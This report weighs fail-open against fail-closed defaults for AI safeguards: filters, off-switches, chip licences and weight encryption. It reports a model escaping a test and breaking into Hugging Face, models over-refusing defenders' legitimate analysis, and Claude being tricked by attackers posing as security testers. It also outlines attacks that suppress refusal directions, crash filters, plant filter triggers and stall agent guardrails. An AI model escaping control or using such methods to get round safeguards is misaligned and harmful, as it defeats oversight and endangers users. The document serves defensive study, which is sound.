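# Fail-secure versus fail-safe design choices for AI safeguards

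## What "fail-safe" and "fail-secure" mean, in door locks and in computers

Fail-safe and fail-secure are terms from engineering and the lock trade for what a protective device does when it fails. A fail-safe lock unlocks when it loses power, while a fail-secure lock stays locked. The same choice arises for any safeguard, including those AI developers now use: filters that catch dangerous requests, switches that stop a system, checks on who may use a model, and protection for the files that hold a trained model. All of these can fail, and developers may or may not have decided in advance what happens when they do.

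Computer scientists use "fail-safe" to mean nearly the opposite of what locksmiths mean by it. The reason is easiest to see by starting with doors.

### A door that loses power

A magnetic lock has an electromagnet fixed to the door frame and a metal plate fixed to the door. Current in the coil produces a magnetic field that holds the plate, with about 1,200 pounds of force (5,300 newtons) in a standard unit. A basic magnetic lock has no bolt or spring, so when the power is cut, the field disappears and the door always opens at a push. Sumner Saphirstein designed the first modern magnetic lock in 1969 for the Montreal Forum, an ice hockey arena, after local authorities raised concerns about locked doors in a fire.

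An electric strike controls the latch instead. It replaces the fixed plate in the frame that an ordinary latch catches in. Its moving part, as the door-hardware writer Lori Greene explains in *Fail safe vs. fail secure*, is a spring-loaded keeper that either traps the latch or lets it pull through. In a fail-secure strike, current frees the keeper. Without current, the keeper still traps the latch, and the door stays locked from the outside. A magnet's failure behaviour follows from the physics, but manufacturers make both fail-secure and fail-safe strikes, and an installer can switch some models between the two by moving two screws.

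Fail-secure hardware is much more common where the lock only controls who comes in. iDigHardware's *FAQs about fail safe and fail secure* (2022) explains that a fail-safe lock on an outside door would unlock the building whenever the power failed. The US National Institutes of Health's bulletin for its research buildings, *Fail Safe vs. Fail Secure Electronic Locksets* (2020), generally requires doors to hazardous areas such as biocontainment labs to be fail-secure, provided that people can still get out. Fail-safe hardware is used on doors where the lock could keep people in. iDigHardware lists magnetic locks, delayed-exit locks, lift-lobby locks and the controlled exits of some health care facilities.

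Most doors let people out in a fire whether the lock is fail-safe or fail-secure, because only the outside is locked. The inside handle of an ordinary office door is mechanical, and turning it pulls the latch out of the keeper whether or not the keeper is locked or the power is on. Firefighters coming in from outside use a key from a key box, or a tool, as they would with any locked door. Greene concludes that the choice between the two kinds of hardware depends more on security than on life safety.

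Stairwell doors need to unlock in an emergency but stay latched. People escaping down a stair may find smoke in it and have to leave at another floor, so the doors must unlock from the stair side. But they are usually fire doors too, and a fire door has to stay latched to hold the fire back. A fail-safe strike would unlock the door by releasing the latch, so the US fire-door standard, NFPA 80, requires fail-secure strikes on fire doors. Designers use a fail-safe lock for the stair instead. When its power fails, the lever on the stair side starts to work, but the latch stays in the frame until somebody turns the lever.

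US workplace law regulates what happens when an exit door's lock fails more than the type of lock used. *Design and construction requirements for exit routes* (2010), a rule from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, requires that workers always be able to open an exit door from inside without a key, tool or special knowledge. It also bans any device on the door whose failure could obstruct an emergency exit. A fail-secure strike can meet these requirements because the inside handle still opens the door when the strike fails. According to an OSHA letter described in J. J. Keller's *Exit strategy*, a "Push to Exit" button that people must press before the panic bar works does not meet them, because someone in a smoke-filled room might never find the button. Prisons and mental institutions may lock exits from the inside, but only if supervisors are continuously on duty and there is a plan for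 getting people out.

English guidance is stricter as written. Under the UK government's *Approved Document B Volume 2* (2019), powered locks on escape doors should unlock when the fire alarm operates, when someone uses an override on the escape side, and when there is a loss of power or a "system error". The relevant paragraph has no exception for locks that only prevent entry, so, read literally, a fail-secure strike with a free inside handle may not comply. Including "system error" also broadens failure beyond power loss, since a software-controlled lock can malfunction while fully powered.

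### The same word, turned round

Engineers outside the lock trade use "fail-safe" for any device that does little or no harm when it fails. Its safe state is the condition it should end up in after a failure. In many nuclear reactors, electromagnets hold neutron-absorbing rods above the core. If the power fails, the rods drop and the chain reaction stops within seconds. The electromagnet in a magnetic door lock also releases when the power fails, but this unlocks the door, whereas in the reactor it shuts the system down. "Safe" describes the result, and which result counts as safe depends on what the designer fears most. Lockmakers were thinking of people behind a door in a fire.

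People who secure computers are usually thinking of an intruder. In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", is that a system should base access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion". Nobody has access unless they meet conditions listed in the rules, an arrangement a locksmith would call fail-secure. Saltzer and Schroeder credited the idea to E. Glaser in 1965, and Saltzer had already described refusal by default as "more fail-safe" in a 1974 paper.

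Their argument rests on what happens when designers make mistakes, since in a large system they will give some objects too little thought. If the rules list who may enter and an entry is missing, a legitimate user is refused and complains, and someone fixes the list. If the rules instead list who may *not* enter, a missing entry lets the wrong person in, and ordinary use of the system gives no sign of it. The case for refusing by default therefore depends partly on how much harm each kind of mistake does and partly on how quickly people notice it. That case is weaker where the people refused can't complain, or where refusing them does serious damage.

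Security engineers now call this rule default deny. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes it in its catalogue of security controls. Under the older wording of the control, given in CSF Tools' *SC-7(5): Deny By Default / Allow By Exception*, a system refuses network traffic at its boundaries unless an exception permits it.

Because "fail-safe" can describe opposite behaviors, the rest of this report uses the clearer terms *fail open* and *fail closed*. A safeguard fails open if whatever it guards stays available when the safeguard breaks, and fails closed if access or operation stops.

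Default deny and failing closed are related but different. Default deny means that a working system refuses any case nobody listed, while failing closed means that a system blocks access when it breaks. A firewall can refuse all unlisted traffic while it works and still leave a path around itself when it crashes. However, writing a check as default deny can also make it fail closed. Suppose a program sends each request to a filter before answering. One programmer writes "refuse if the filter reports danger, otherwise answer", and another writes "answer if the filter reports no danger, otherwise refuse". The two versions behave identically while the filter works. If the filter crashes and reports nothing, the first version answers every request and the second refuses every request, even if neither programmer thought about crashes.

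NIST has a separate control for breakdowns, which myctrl.tools reproduces in *SC-7(18) Fail Secure*. There, "fail secure" means that when a boundary device such as a router or firewall stops working, the system does not enter a state "where intended security properties no longer hold". The failure must not let anything in from outside or let anything out without authorisation. NIST therefore uses "secure" as locksmiths do, even though Saltzer and Schroeder used "safe" differently from locksmiths. Another control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, "fail in known state", leaves each organisation to name the state a system should fail into. This is closer to the engineers' safe state, because the right state could be open or closed.

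The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, added "Mishandling of Exceptional Conditions" to the 2025 edition of its list of the ten main security risks in web applications. According to eSecurity Planet's *OWASP Top 10 2025 Released*, the entry covers error handling that leaves a system insecure when something unexpected happens, including systems that fail open when they should deny access, and the remedy is to design them to fail closed. The training company Secure Code Warrior, in *New Risk Category on the OWASP Top Ten* (2025), adds that an application may not notice the problem at all. Software generally has to detect that a safeguard has failed before any default can take effect, whereas a magnetic lock releases the door simply because it has lost power. A filter that hangs or returns stale answers may appear from outside to be working.

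### Breakdown, misjudgement and attack

A default determines what happens when a safeguard stops working, such as when the power goes out, a server crashes, or a signal fails to arrive. It helps much less when a safeguard goes wrong in other ways.

A safeguard can be running normally and still make a wrong decision. A card reader may reject an employee's valid card, or a filter may allow a request for help with a weapon. A filter may also block a harmless request, an error usually called a false positive. The system detects no fault in any of these cases, so its failure default doesn't apply. Default deny makes mistakes in a list of rules more likely to result in refusal, but it doesn't help when a filter classifies a dangerous request as safe.

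Some attackers fool a safeguard while it is running, which again leaves the default untouched. Others break it on purpose to trigger the default. An intruder who can cut off a magnetic lock's power supply and any backup battery can open the door, so such locks suit high-security sites poorly. Crashing a safeguard that fails closed doesn't let the attacker in, but it can shut out everybody who depends on what lies behind it. Saltzer and Schroeder counted such "unauthorized denial of use" among the three basic kinds of security violation, alongside stealing information and altering it, and their examples included firing a bullet into a computer.

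### What "open" and "closed" mean for AI

A door lock can block entry while still allowing exit, because people enter and leave from opposite sides. AI safeguards can rarely separate legitimate from harmful use this way, since a toxicologist and a poisoner may type the same question.

**Refusals and filters.** Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and many add a safety classifier, a smaller AI model that screens requests or answers and blocks those it flags as dangerous. A trained refusal has no separate part that can lose power, so it fails almost entirely because the model misjudges a request or a user tricks it. A classifier can also crash. If it fails open, requests go to the model unscreened. If it fails closed, users get no answer until it works again, unless the developer has arranged for a weaker model to step in.

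**Off-switches** halt an AI system or the chips it runs on. An off-switch guards the system's operation, so it fails open if the system keeps running after the switch breaks, and fails closed if the system stops. A button that sends a "halt" command fails open, because the command never arrives if someone cuts the wire. A dead man's switch fails closed, because it stops the system unless it keeps receiving a signal to continue, and cutting the wire ends that signal. Chips that need a regularly renewed licence to keep computing would work the same way.

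Developers restrict some models, or some of their abilities, to users whose identity or profession they have verified. If the access check fails open, anyone can use them during the outage. If it fails closed, nobody can, including hospitals and security teams that have already passed verification.

Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Developers protect them with encryption, restricted permissions and limits on what can leave the network. If the system that grants permission goes down and the protection fails open, the weights can be read or copied without a permission check. If it fails closed, nobody can access them, including the staff and servers that need them to run the model.

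## The case for locking when a safeguard fails

The main argument for failing closed is that attackers can break a safeguard on purpose. If it fails open, anyone who can break it can bypass it, and breaking a safeguard can be easier than fooling it. Someone who can't trick a filter into approving a dangerous request might still flood its server with traffic until it crashes, but that gets them an answer only if the filter fails open.

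People who favour failing closed also argue that some harms can't be undone. Staff can restart a service that shut down by mistake, but nobody can recall a stolen model or weapon instructions that have spread. Saltzer and Schroeder preferred refusing access by default partly because people notice wrongful refusals. The argument from permanent harm goes further, because noticing a leak doesn't help much if it can't be reversed.

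Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, apply this reasoning to the training of AI models. They want governments to be able to block very large training runs "before potentially uncontrollable capabilities emerge" by controlling access to chips. They don't think testing a model for dangerous abilities is enough, because tests can miss dangers that nobody thought to look for. Among other tools, they propose a chip that works only while it has a valid licence. They acknowledge that some of their mechanisms, especially those that need new hardware, aren't ready to use. One co-author is from the campaign group PauseAI.

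### Chips that stop without permission

A command to stop is little use against stolen or smuggled chips. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that an "off" signal cannot reliably reach a chip that is shielded, offline and in an unknown place. Petrie proposes a dead man's switch, which stops the chip when its permission to run expires, so nobody has to find the chip.

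Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, had already designed a version that chipmakers could deliver as an update to firmware, the low-level software that runs a chip. A regulator issues licences, small signed files that each allow one named chip a certain number of clock cycles. The paper's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, or just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second. When the chip starts up, it checks for a valid, unused licence and won't compute anything without one. If it finds one, it records the licence as used, counts down the cycles as it works, and halts at zero unless it has another licence. Licences of this general kind are already in commercial use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy a licence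 to unlock certain chip functions.

The firmware version has a single point of failure, so a skilled attacker with physical access to the chip might get round it. Petrie's 2025 design therefore spreads the check across thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each block does a simple job that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data, and does it only while it has permission:

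1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero, so it won't do its job.
2. The block generates a random number and sends it to whoever authorises the chip, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that particular number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and, if it is valid, raises its allowance.
5. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the block halts.

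The random number stops an owner from using the same licence twice, because each licence works only for the number it was issued for. Petrie calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new number matching an earlier one would be about 10<sup>-25</sup>. The block checks signatures with a public key built into its circuit. Only the authoriser has the private key needed to make those signatures, so an attacker who takes the chip apart won't find it there.

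An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks on a chip without damaging the working circuits beside them, and then do the same to the next chip, whereas attackers usually need to find only one weakness. The blocks would take up little room. A compact signature-checking circuit needs roughly 9,000 logic gates, which brings a block to about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need 400 million transistors, about 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100 AI chip.

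A security block stops when no licence arrives, whether the network is down or the chip is stolen. Like a magnetic lock, it can therefore respond to a failure without detecting it.

But this means honest owners and thieves get the same allowance. Suppose each licence allows enough operations for three days of continuous work. If a storm cuts a data centre's connection just after a renewal, the operator has three days to restore the link before the chips stop working. A thief who takes over the chips also gets up to three days. A longer licence would give both more time. The allowance is measured in operations rather than hours, so a chip that worked only half the time would last six days.

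A restart is harsher because it sets any remaining allowance to zero. A thief who has to unplug a chip to carry it away therefore can't use what was left. But if the power fails briefly while the network is down, an honest operator's chips all stop until the operator can reach the authoriser. The 2024 design is less strict. The chip loses the rest of its current licence when it powers off, but it could store several unused licences and start on the next. However, owners could also stockpile licences and keep working after the regulator had stopped issuing them. In the main 2025 design, a licence has to match a number the block has just generated, so licences saved from before a restart wouldn't work.

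O'Gara and colleagues say it is an open research question how much work a licence should allow, since smaller licences mean more frequent renewals. They also note that a chip without a licence could run at reduced capacity instead of shutting down.

Petrie also considers failures outside the chip. In case the network connection is lost, Petrie suggests issuing licences that last for days and having other channels ready, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. Losing the signing keys would be much worse. If an attacker destroyed every copy, all the chips would stop permanently once their allowances ran out, so Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places and holding the keys in specialised secure hardware. An attacker who stole the keys could sign unlimited licences. To guard against this, Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to sign together,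 and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft doesn't unlock them all.

Even a dead man's switch can fail open if someone steals the key, because the chips can't distinguish the thief's licences from real ones. Backups protect against a key being deleted, but they also give a thief more copies to steal. Requiring more parties to sign makes theft harder, but the absence of any one of them could stop the chips. Petrie's earlier paper suggests a compromise in which the chips accept signatures from a fraction of the regulators, such as two out of three. The chips could then keep working if one regulator lost its key, and a thief would need to steal two.

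A faulty security block could stop a chip that has permission to run. Petrie thinks chipmakers can manage this risk with the techniques they already use for other components. The off-switch is still only a design. New hardware takes years to develop, and replacing the chips already in use takes longer.

### Refusals that don't depend on one feature

A model's trained refusals can also have a single point of failure. Language models represent a prompt internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers have found patterns in these numbers, called refusal directions, that are stronger when a prompt is harmful. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) found that suppressing just one such direction made refusal collapse in four models. All six kinds of jailbreak they tested, which are prompts designed to get around refusals, also weakened this direction, by as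 much as 83%. Earlier work had shown that refusal involves several features, but the others evidently didn't take over when this one failed. Coalson and Hong therefore describe refusal in current models as fail-open.

Their defence trains a model to refuse by several independent routes. In each round of training, the researchers find the direction that refusal currently depends on, block it along with those from earlier rounds, and train the model to refuse harmful prompts anyway. The model then has to develop a new route. The training also keeps the model's answers to harmless prompts close to the originals, since otherwise it could learn to refuse everything. The researchers ran ten rounds on each of five open models with 2 to 14 billion parameters.

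The six jailbreaks succeeded 1.6% of the time on average against the trained models, compared with 11% to 48% against the original models, depending on the model. With four other training methods, the average was between 2.1% and 11.1%, and the difference from the best of them wasn't quite statistically significant. One jailbreak still worked 21.5% of the time against one of the trained models. So the results are good evidence that the training helps, but weaker evidence that it is the best method. The models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, which may behave differently.

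In a further experiment on one model, Llama 3 8B, Coalson and Hong tested whether the routes were independent. After the full training, removing all ten directions raised the share of harmful requests the model answered from 0% to only 1%. They also trained a comparison version, blocking only the newest direction in each round. It too learned several refusal directions, but these depended on each other, and with all of them removed it answered 97% of harmful requests.

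The trained models complied with 88.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 70.5% to 77.8% for the rival methods. The 88.5% is an average over two sets of prompts. Compliance hardly changed on ordinary requests, at about 97%, but it fell from about 92% in the original models to 80% on harmless prompts that look dangerous. People with legitimate questions about sensitive subjects are therefore the most likely to be refused unnecessarily.

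If one route fails, another can still trigger a refusal, but if every route fails, the model answers by default. The method therefore provides redundancy rather than default deny, so it would be misleading to treat "fail-closed" here as meaning what it does for a lock.

Redundancy also helps less when one attack weakens every route. If five routes each failed independently one time in ten, all five would fail together only once in 100,000 times. In the tests on Llama 3 8B, the jailbreaks weakened all five normally active directions by 10% to 58%, so the failures weren't independent. Petrie's chip has thousands of blocks, but each block also halts by default. To make refusal the default in the same way, a developer would need something outside the model, such as a program that releases an answer only after a classifier has approved it.

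### Weights that stay encrypted

The case for failing closed is clearest for model weights, because a developer can't get them back once they're stolen or leaked. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) reported that at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had already leaked permanently. To run a stolen model, a thief with the weights needs only enough computing power and the model's basic structure, which is harder to keep secret than the weights. The thief can then use the model without the developer's filters, account checks or monitoring, and the developer can't switch off the copy.

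Encryption keeps a model's weights locked by default. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer can keep them encrypted except inside an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory even the operating system can't read. A separate key service holds the decryption key. To get it, the enclave sends a hardware-signed document that identifies the code it is running and includes a temporary public key. The key service checks the signature and the code. If both are right, it encrypts the decryption key with the temporary key and sends the result, which only that enclave can read.

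If the check fails, the key service crashes, or someone cuts the connection, the enclave gets no key and the weights stay encrypted. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when an enclave needs to decrypt the weights. An enclave needs the key only when it loads the model, so a short outage should stop new servers from starting without shutting down those already running.

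The arrangement can still fail open. An attacker who takes over an administrator's cloud account may be able to edit the key service's policy and give themselves access. An old enclave with a known flaw is also dangerous if it still has permission to request the key. And a thief can copy the encrypted weights and wait, hoping the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption.

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to withstand the most capable states, goes further. Only tested and signed code could run on systems with direct access to the weights, and the weights would be decrypted only inside the AI chip. The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave, which would protect the weights even if the other measures failed. Leading models' weights fill terabytes, and at an illustrative speed of one megabit per second,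 copying a single terabyte would take about three months. The developer would face the same limit, so it would have to move large files on encrypted physical media and might find it impractical to train one model across several sites.

Current hardware falls short of this. Thiergart and colleagues note that makers of commercial AI chips don't design against physical attacks. Experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked this kind of hardware protection fourth in importance among priorities for AI security, and a tamper-proof module for storing weights eighth. Speed is becoming less of an obstacle. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) found that, after tuning, models ran almost as fast with the protection as without it.

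Developers who encrypt a model's weights can't use them without the key. For models that need the strictest protection, Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe destroying the unencrypted copies once the encrypted version is ready, because unencrypted copies are easier to steal. If the developers then lose the key, they lose the model. The risk may be greater when the key never leaves the enclave, as RAND recommends for its two highest security levels. Some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the key would have to stay in the memory of an enclave that never shuts down, and a power failure could erase it.

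The developer would then have to train the model again. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. The computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing more than fourfold a year, according to O'Gara and colleagues, so replacing a leading model today would probably cost far more. The developer would still have its data, code and chips, but the retrained model would behave slightly differently, and the developer would have to repeat its safety tests before releasing it.

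## The case for staying open when a safeguard fails

People who favour failing open argue that closing a service mostly affects ordinary users. Suppose an AI service receives a million requests an hour, and one in 10,000 is dangerous. If its filter crashes for an hour and the service closes, it turns away 999,900 harmless requests to stop 100 dangerous ones. The model's trained refusals still work without the filter and would probably catch some of those 100. Some of the people turned away may need an answer urgently, and the service may be part of a product that stops working without it.

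This gives every request equal weight, which is reasonable if the worst outcome is an offensive joke but not if it is working instructions for making a weapon. The other main argument for staying open, which doesn't depend on counting requests, is that an attacker can shut other people out by breaking a safeguard that fails closed.

### Filters that let requests through

Azure OpenAI, which businesses use to run OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud, has a filter that fails open. The filter uses classifiers to check prompts and answers for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, if the filter is down or can't finish in time, the request "still completes without content filtering".

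When the filter doesn't run, the application that sent the request gets little warning. It receives HTTP code 200, which means success, and the answer is in its usual place, with the usual marker showing that the model finished normally. The sign of trouble is an error entry in the response's `content_filter_results` section, with the message "The contents are not filtered". When the filter blocks a prompt, by contrast, the application receives an HTTP 400 (bad request) error and no answer.

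Microsoft advises developers to check for this entry. If they don't check, or don't know to, their application will show users an unfiltered answer as if it had been filtered. Developers who do check can withhold the answer, so that the application fails closed even though Microsoft's filter fails open.

Microsoft doesn't explain the default in its documentation and doesn't appear to have published a reason elsewhere. One likely reason is that many businesses build products on the service, and a filter that failed closed would interrupt all of them at once. Microsoft also monitors the service for misuse, so it may catch some abuse afterwards, though it couldn't take back an answer the service had already given.

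Some companies let the customer choose what happens when a safeguard fails. A gateway is a program that sits between an application and the AI models it uses, and it can send each request to a filter first. *Guardrail Behavior*, part of the AISIX gateway's documentation, describes a setting called `fail_open`. If the setting is on and the filter doesn't respond, the gateway passes the request to the model unchecked and records why. If the setting is off, the gateway refuses the request. Most filters have a separate setting for answers, so a customer could let unchecked requests through but hold back unchecked answers.

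The fail-open setting was on by default before version 0.11.0 and has been off by default since. The developers suggest turning it on where availability matters more than enforcement. Even with the setting off, the gateway lets some material through unchecked, such as uploaded files, so a customer who has chosen to fail closed could wrongly assume that they have been screened.

### Refusals during an attack

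Safeguards can also shut out legitimate users even when they are working. In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the networking company's security research group, complained that refusals by AI models slow defenders down during cyberattacks. Security analysts often need a model to explain malicious code, but the model may refuse because an attacker could ask the same thing. The analyst then has to do the work by hand. Attackers can avoid the problem by choosing a model with fewer restrictions.

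Talos's example is a July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test. Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, on their own computers, and did in hours analysis that would usually take days.

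Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, complained about the refusals in an interview for Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), saying that during an incident "you can't have your tools refusing to examine malicious payloads".

It isn't clear how much the refusals delayed the response. Talos says that changing models caused a delay, but Hugging Face reports no delay. Hugging Face says its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advises defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack. Talos goes further, saying organisations should control the safeguards on the models they use for security. Both companies have a commercial interest in the question, since Cisco sells security products and Hugging Face's business is built around open models.

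If a model relaxes its refusals for defenders, attackers can pose as defenders. Anthropic found that hackers had tricked its model Claude into helping with an espionage campaign, partly by telling Claude it worked for a legitimate security firm and was doing defensive testing. Developers can instead check who is asking. After the break-in, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme for cyber defenders (OpenAI, 2026). But this works best for teams that have passed the checks before an attack begins.

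Talos's complaint also depends on what attackers can get elsewhere. If they can download an equally good model, refusals slow defenders down and protect almost nobody. Talos says open models have closed most of the gap in reasoning with the leading commercial ones. But some of the gap remains, and Talos also says the newest commercial models have stronger hacking abilities, so refusals may still deny attackers something useful.

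### Turning a safeguard against its users

An attacker may want a safeguard to block other users' harmless requests, and *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (Zhang, Xiong and Mao, 2024) shows how to make it do so. Many applications put the user's input into a fixed template before sending it to the model. An attacker who could change that template, perhaps by tampering with a settings file, could add a short text that sets off the filter every time.

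The researchers used a program to find short text that didn't look obviously harmful. About 30 characters were enough to make Llama Guard 3, Meta's publicly released filter model, block more than 97% of harmless requests. They also tried two existing defences, which made the attack less effective but left the filter catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests.

Those results came from a filter whose weights the researchers could inspect. Against GPT-4o, a commercial model they could only send requests to, the attack caused at most 15.5% of harmless requests to be blocked. The attacker also needs a way into the victim's application, and someone with that access could often disrupt it in simpler ways. Zhang and colleagues argue that the attack would be harder to notice than those alternatives.

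Later research found an attack that doesn't require a break-in. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) altered harmless photos to make filters treat them as dangerous, with changes too slight for people to notice. An attacker could post such photos online and wait for people to use them in their own requests. The researchers tested four filters on everyday photos, paired with realistic requests they hadn't used when making the alterations. The attack succeeded 70% to 86% of the time, depending on the filter and the size of the changes.

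Compressing the images, as many websites do, helped only a little, cutting the attack's success rate from 78% to 71% in one test. The researchers could also choose which violation the filter flagged. They made one filter label harmless photos as violent crime about 81% of the time, which could get a user into trouble if the service punishes repeated violations.

But this attack also requires the filter's weights, and photos altered to fool one filter fooled another less than 4% of the time. Services that use a publicly available filter without changing it are therefore most at risk.

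A filter can accidentally lock someone out in a similar way. Some coding tools resend the whole conversation with every request. AISIX's *Guardrail Behavior* explains that one old message that breaks a rule can then block everything the user sends for the rest of the session, even after the model has answered it. Customers can avoid this by having the gateway check only the newest messages.

The filter hasn't broken down in any of these cases, so they support making filters less quick to block, not making them fail open. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, tested the failure default itself. They studied AI agents, which carry out tasks by clicking on web pages or running code, and the guardrails that review each action before an agent takes it. Their attack hides text in a web page that makes the guardrail reason for far longer than it needs to. On a mock shopping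 site, it increased the average check from 1.3 seconds to 35.

An operator could set a time limit on each check, but would then have to decide whether to block or allow an action when its check times out. The researchers tested both choices on ten shopping tasks with a 30-second limit. Without an attack, the agent completed five tasks. When the system blocked actions whose checks timed out, the agent lost 34 of its 55 actions and completed three tasks. When the system allowed those actions, the agent completed six. In one of the six, however, ten checks timed out, and the agent filled in payment details and submitted the payment without review.

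Ten tasks are too few to read much into the difference between three, five and six. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the attacker wins whichever default the operator chooses, but a failed shopping task is usually a nuisance, while an unreviewed payment can lose someone money. For an agent that can spend money, the experiment therefore supports blocking more than allowing.

Blocking disrupts more work when many agents share a guardrail. In one test, several agents had to wait for the same guardrail to check their work. When one of them read a document containing an attack, the others waited about two minutes, and the system completed 23% less work.

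### Kill switches as targets

Nvidia makes a similar argument about chips. A kill switch lets someone disable a chip remotely, and Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (2025) calls building one in "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Nvidia's processors are used in hospital scanners, air-traffic radar and city traffic systems as well as in AI, and the company argues that a kill switch would create a single point of failure in all of them. It also objects to letting outsiders control a machine somebody else has bought, and compares this to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

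Nvidia's historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US government introduced in 1993. It was designed to let the government read what users had encrypted. Security researchers found serious flaws in it, and the government eventually dropped the project after strong opposition.

Nvidia has a commercial interest in opposing a kill switch, which could put off buyers and make it easier for governments to restrict its sales, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. One reply to the argument is that several parties could share the power to sign licences, as Petrie suggests, so nobody would have to control the switch alone.

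Sharing that power protects against theft better than against sabotage, because an attacker could still shut chips down by blocking new licences. A design flaw repeated in every chip would also remain a single point of failure, however many people held the keys. Governments could limit the damage by requiring switches only in the data-centre chips that run the largest AI systems. That would spare the chips inside scanners and radar, but a hospital that relies on an AI model running in one of those data centres would still be at risk.

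The US Chip Security Act, a bill still before a House committee in early 2026, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location, but not a kill switch. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for the bill, claims that it forbids kill switches, but the wording quoted there says only that the bill may not be read as requiring one.

### When stopping does harm

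Whether stopping is safe depends on where and when a machine stops, though engineers often treat it as the safe state. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco affected about 130,000 customers and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that they could go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and some cars stood in the road waiting for a reply, which added to the traffic jams. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

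The cars handled most of the dark traffic lights. Waymo said they had crossed more than 7,000 that day, and that it had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its service was smaller. In effect, those checks failed closed, because a car that got no answer stayed where it was. That is sensible for one confused car on a quiet street, but when many cars do it during a blackout, they can block the roads that fire engines and ambulances need. The power cut both caused the flood of confirmation requests and made stationary cars more of a hazard.

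Stopping a software agent abruptly can do damage too. Suppose an agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and an off-switch halts it halfway. Some records are now in the old system and some in the new one, and staff may not know which. If the agent had charged a customer's card but not yet placed the order, the customer has paid for an order that doesn't exist. If it had opened a gap in a firewall to run a test, the gap stays open.

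Databases partly solve this problem with transactions, which group several changes so that either all of them take effect or, if a crash interrupts them, none do. But a transaction usually covers only one database, and it can't unsend an email or reverse a payment made through another company. For work like that, a developer can have the agent finish its current step before it stops, or keep a record of how to undo each step.

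Letting the agent wind down makes sense if the problem is a lost connection or a crashed filter. But if the operator is stopping the agent because it is doing something dangerous, a few more minutes would let it do more harm, so the operator has to halt it at once and leave the repairs to a separate program or a person.

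## What decides the choice: the cost of each error, a usable fallback, and who can trigger the lock

People who agree on what failing open and failing closed do can still choose differently, because they disagree about how bad each kind of mistake is. The choice also depends on whether the system has an option between open and closed, whether users can tell what has happened, and who can close the system.

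### What each mistake costs

Suppose a filter has crashed and a request arrives that nobody can check. Let *p* be the chance that the request is harmful, *H* the harm it does if it gets through, and *B* the cost of blocking it if it is harmless. Letting it through costs *pH* on average. Blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*, since blocking only does damage when the request was harmless. Closing is therefore better when

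*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*

Simply counting requests, as in the earlier example of a crashed filter, amounts to setting *H* equal to *B*. Closing would then make sense only if more than half of all requests were harmful. If *H* is much larger than *B*, a far smaller share would justify closing.

The numbers below are invented, and *B* is $1 throughout.

| Chance that a request is harmful | Harm if it gets through | Average cost of opening | Average cost of closing | Cheaper choice |
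| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 million | $1 billion | $100 | $1 | Close |
| 1 in 10 million | $10,000 | $0.001 | $1 | Open |
| 1 in 1,000 | $10,000 | $10 | $1 | Close |

The first row could be a model able to help someone build a biological weapon, and the second a chatbot whose worst answer helps with a small fraud. The third row is the same chatbot after attackers have learned to wait for outages. An operator who measures *p* on an ordinary day and then lets the filter fail open may therefore underestimate the risk, because failing open attracts attackers. Failing closed attracts people who want to disrupt the service, and they can make outages longer and more frequent, though they don't make any single request more dangerous.

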